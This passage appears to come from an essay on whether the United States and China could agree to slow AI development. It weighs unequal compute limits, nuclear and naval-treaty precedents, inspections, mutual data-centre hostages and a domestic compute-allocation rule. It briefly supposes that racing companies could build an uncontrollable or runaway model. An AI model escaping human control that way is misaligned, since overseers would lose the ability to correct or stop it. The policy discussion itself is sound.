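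Judging by his refusal to accept a "deep second position", Trump objects to a slowdown because he thinks the country in front shouldn't stop. But the United States would not fall to second place if both countries stopped on the same day. The leading country also has a reason of its own to slow down, since its companies are likely to build an uncontrollable model first. However, a lead is worth more if AI is about to become much more powerful, so the forecasts that make a slowdown urgent also make it harder for the leading country to accept.

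China's fear of being held back draws on the example of the Soviet Union. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall recounts telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that the Americans and Soviets had taken over a decade to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Beall wants the two countries to cooperate only against weaponised and runaway AI, and to compete without restraint on everything else. That would be easier to agree on than a slowdown, but it offers no protection if the unrestrained competition produces the runaway AI.

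China's nuclear policy supports the same conclusion. Kimmel argues that China is racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and that this is the closest parallel to AI. In 2020, when Washington wanted China to join its nuclear talks with Russia, a Chinese official said China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level.

The nuclear parallel is strong but not exact. China can deter an attack with far fewer warheads than the United States has, and it can build more whenever it wants. In AI, it can't quickly make enough chips to close the gap. If Chinese leaders concluded that superintelligence was a few years away and that American companies would get there first, they would prefer a slowdown to losing. Kokotajlo expects them to reach that conclusion eventually. Friedman doubts it, because they might understand the danger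 and still prefer weaker AI that the Party controls.

### Could unequal limits make the exchange acceptable?

Countries have accepted unequal limits before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each kept. In return, the two powers promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio throughout, but it lasted while Japan's leaders thought they couldn't win a race to build warships. In 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

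Unequal limits on AI could work in a similar way. The United States might keep more computing power while China received American research methods, which is roughly the exchange in Plan A. American companies would give up their secrets and the income from stronger models, while China would give up the chance to overtake them without being detected and have to admit foreign inspectors to sites its military may also use.

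Kokotajlo stresses that the United States would keep its lead in computing power under this plan, but the lead would be much smaller. According to Forethought, the US share of the world's computing power would fall from 80% to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. The United States would then have less than twice as much computing power as China, down from ten times as much. Friedman therefore thinks Washington would reject the terms that would attract Beijing, and that inspections can't make a deal possible if there are no terms both sides would accept.

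A range exists only if the smallest lead Washington would accept is no larger than the largest Beijing would tolerate. If Washington insists on at least three months and Beijing will tolerate up to five, they can agree on four. If Washington needs six, they can't agree without adding something else to the deal, such as chips. Washington hasn't agreed internally on how large a lead is enough, so its negotiators might not recognise an acceptable offer.

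Plan A's method of enforcement is also unequal. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if the agreement failed. New chips might also stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own in return. Both countries would then have roughly the chips they had before the deal, and the United States would again have ten times as many as China.

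China would therefore have a strong reason not to carry out its threat, and Washington would know it. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could make that decision automatically, but this would be hard to reconcile with the understanding in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

Kokotajlo now thinks Plan A should have begun with American regulation instead of a treaty. He tentatively suggests that Washington require AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and at most 20% for research and training. He guesses that research and training now take about half. He thinks the rule might slow American progress by 25% to 50%, and that Chinese progress would slow with it. Washington could check compliance at home without the unfinished technology, and could repeal the rule if China raced ahead.
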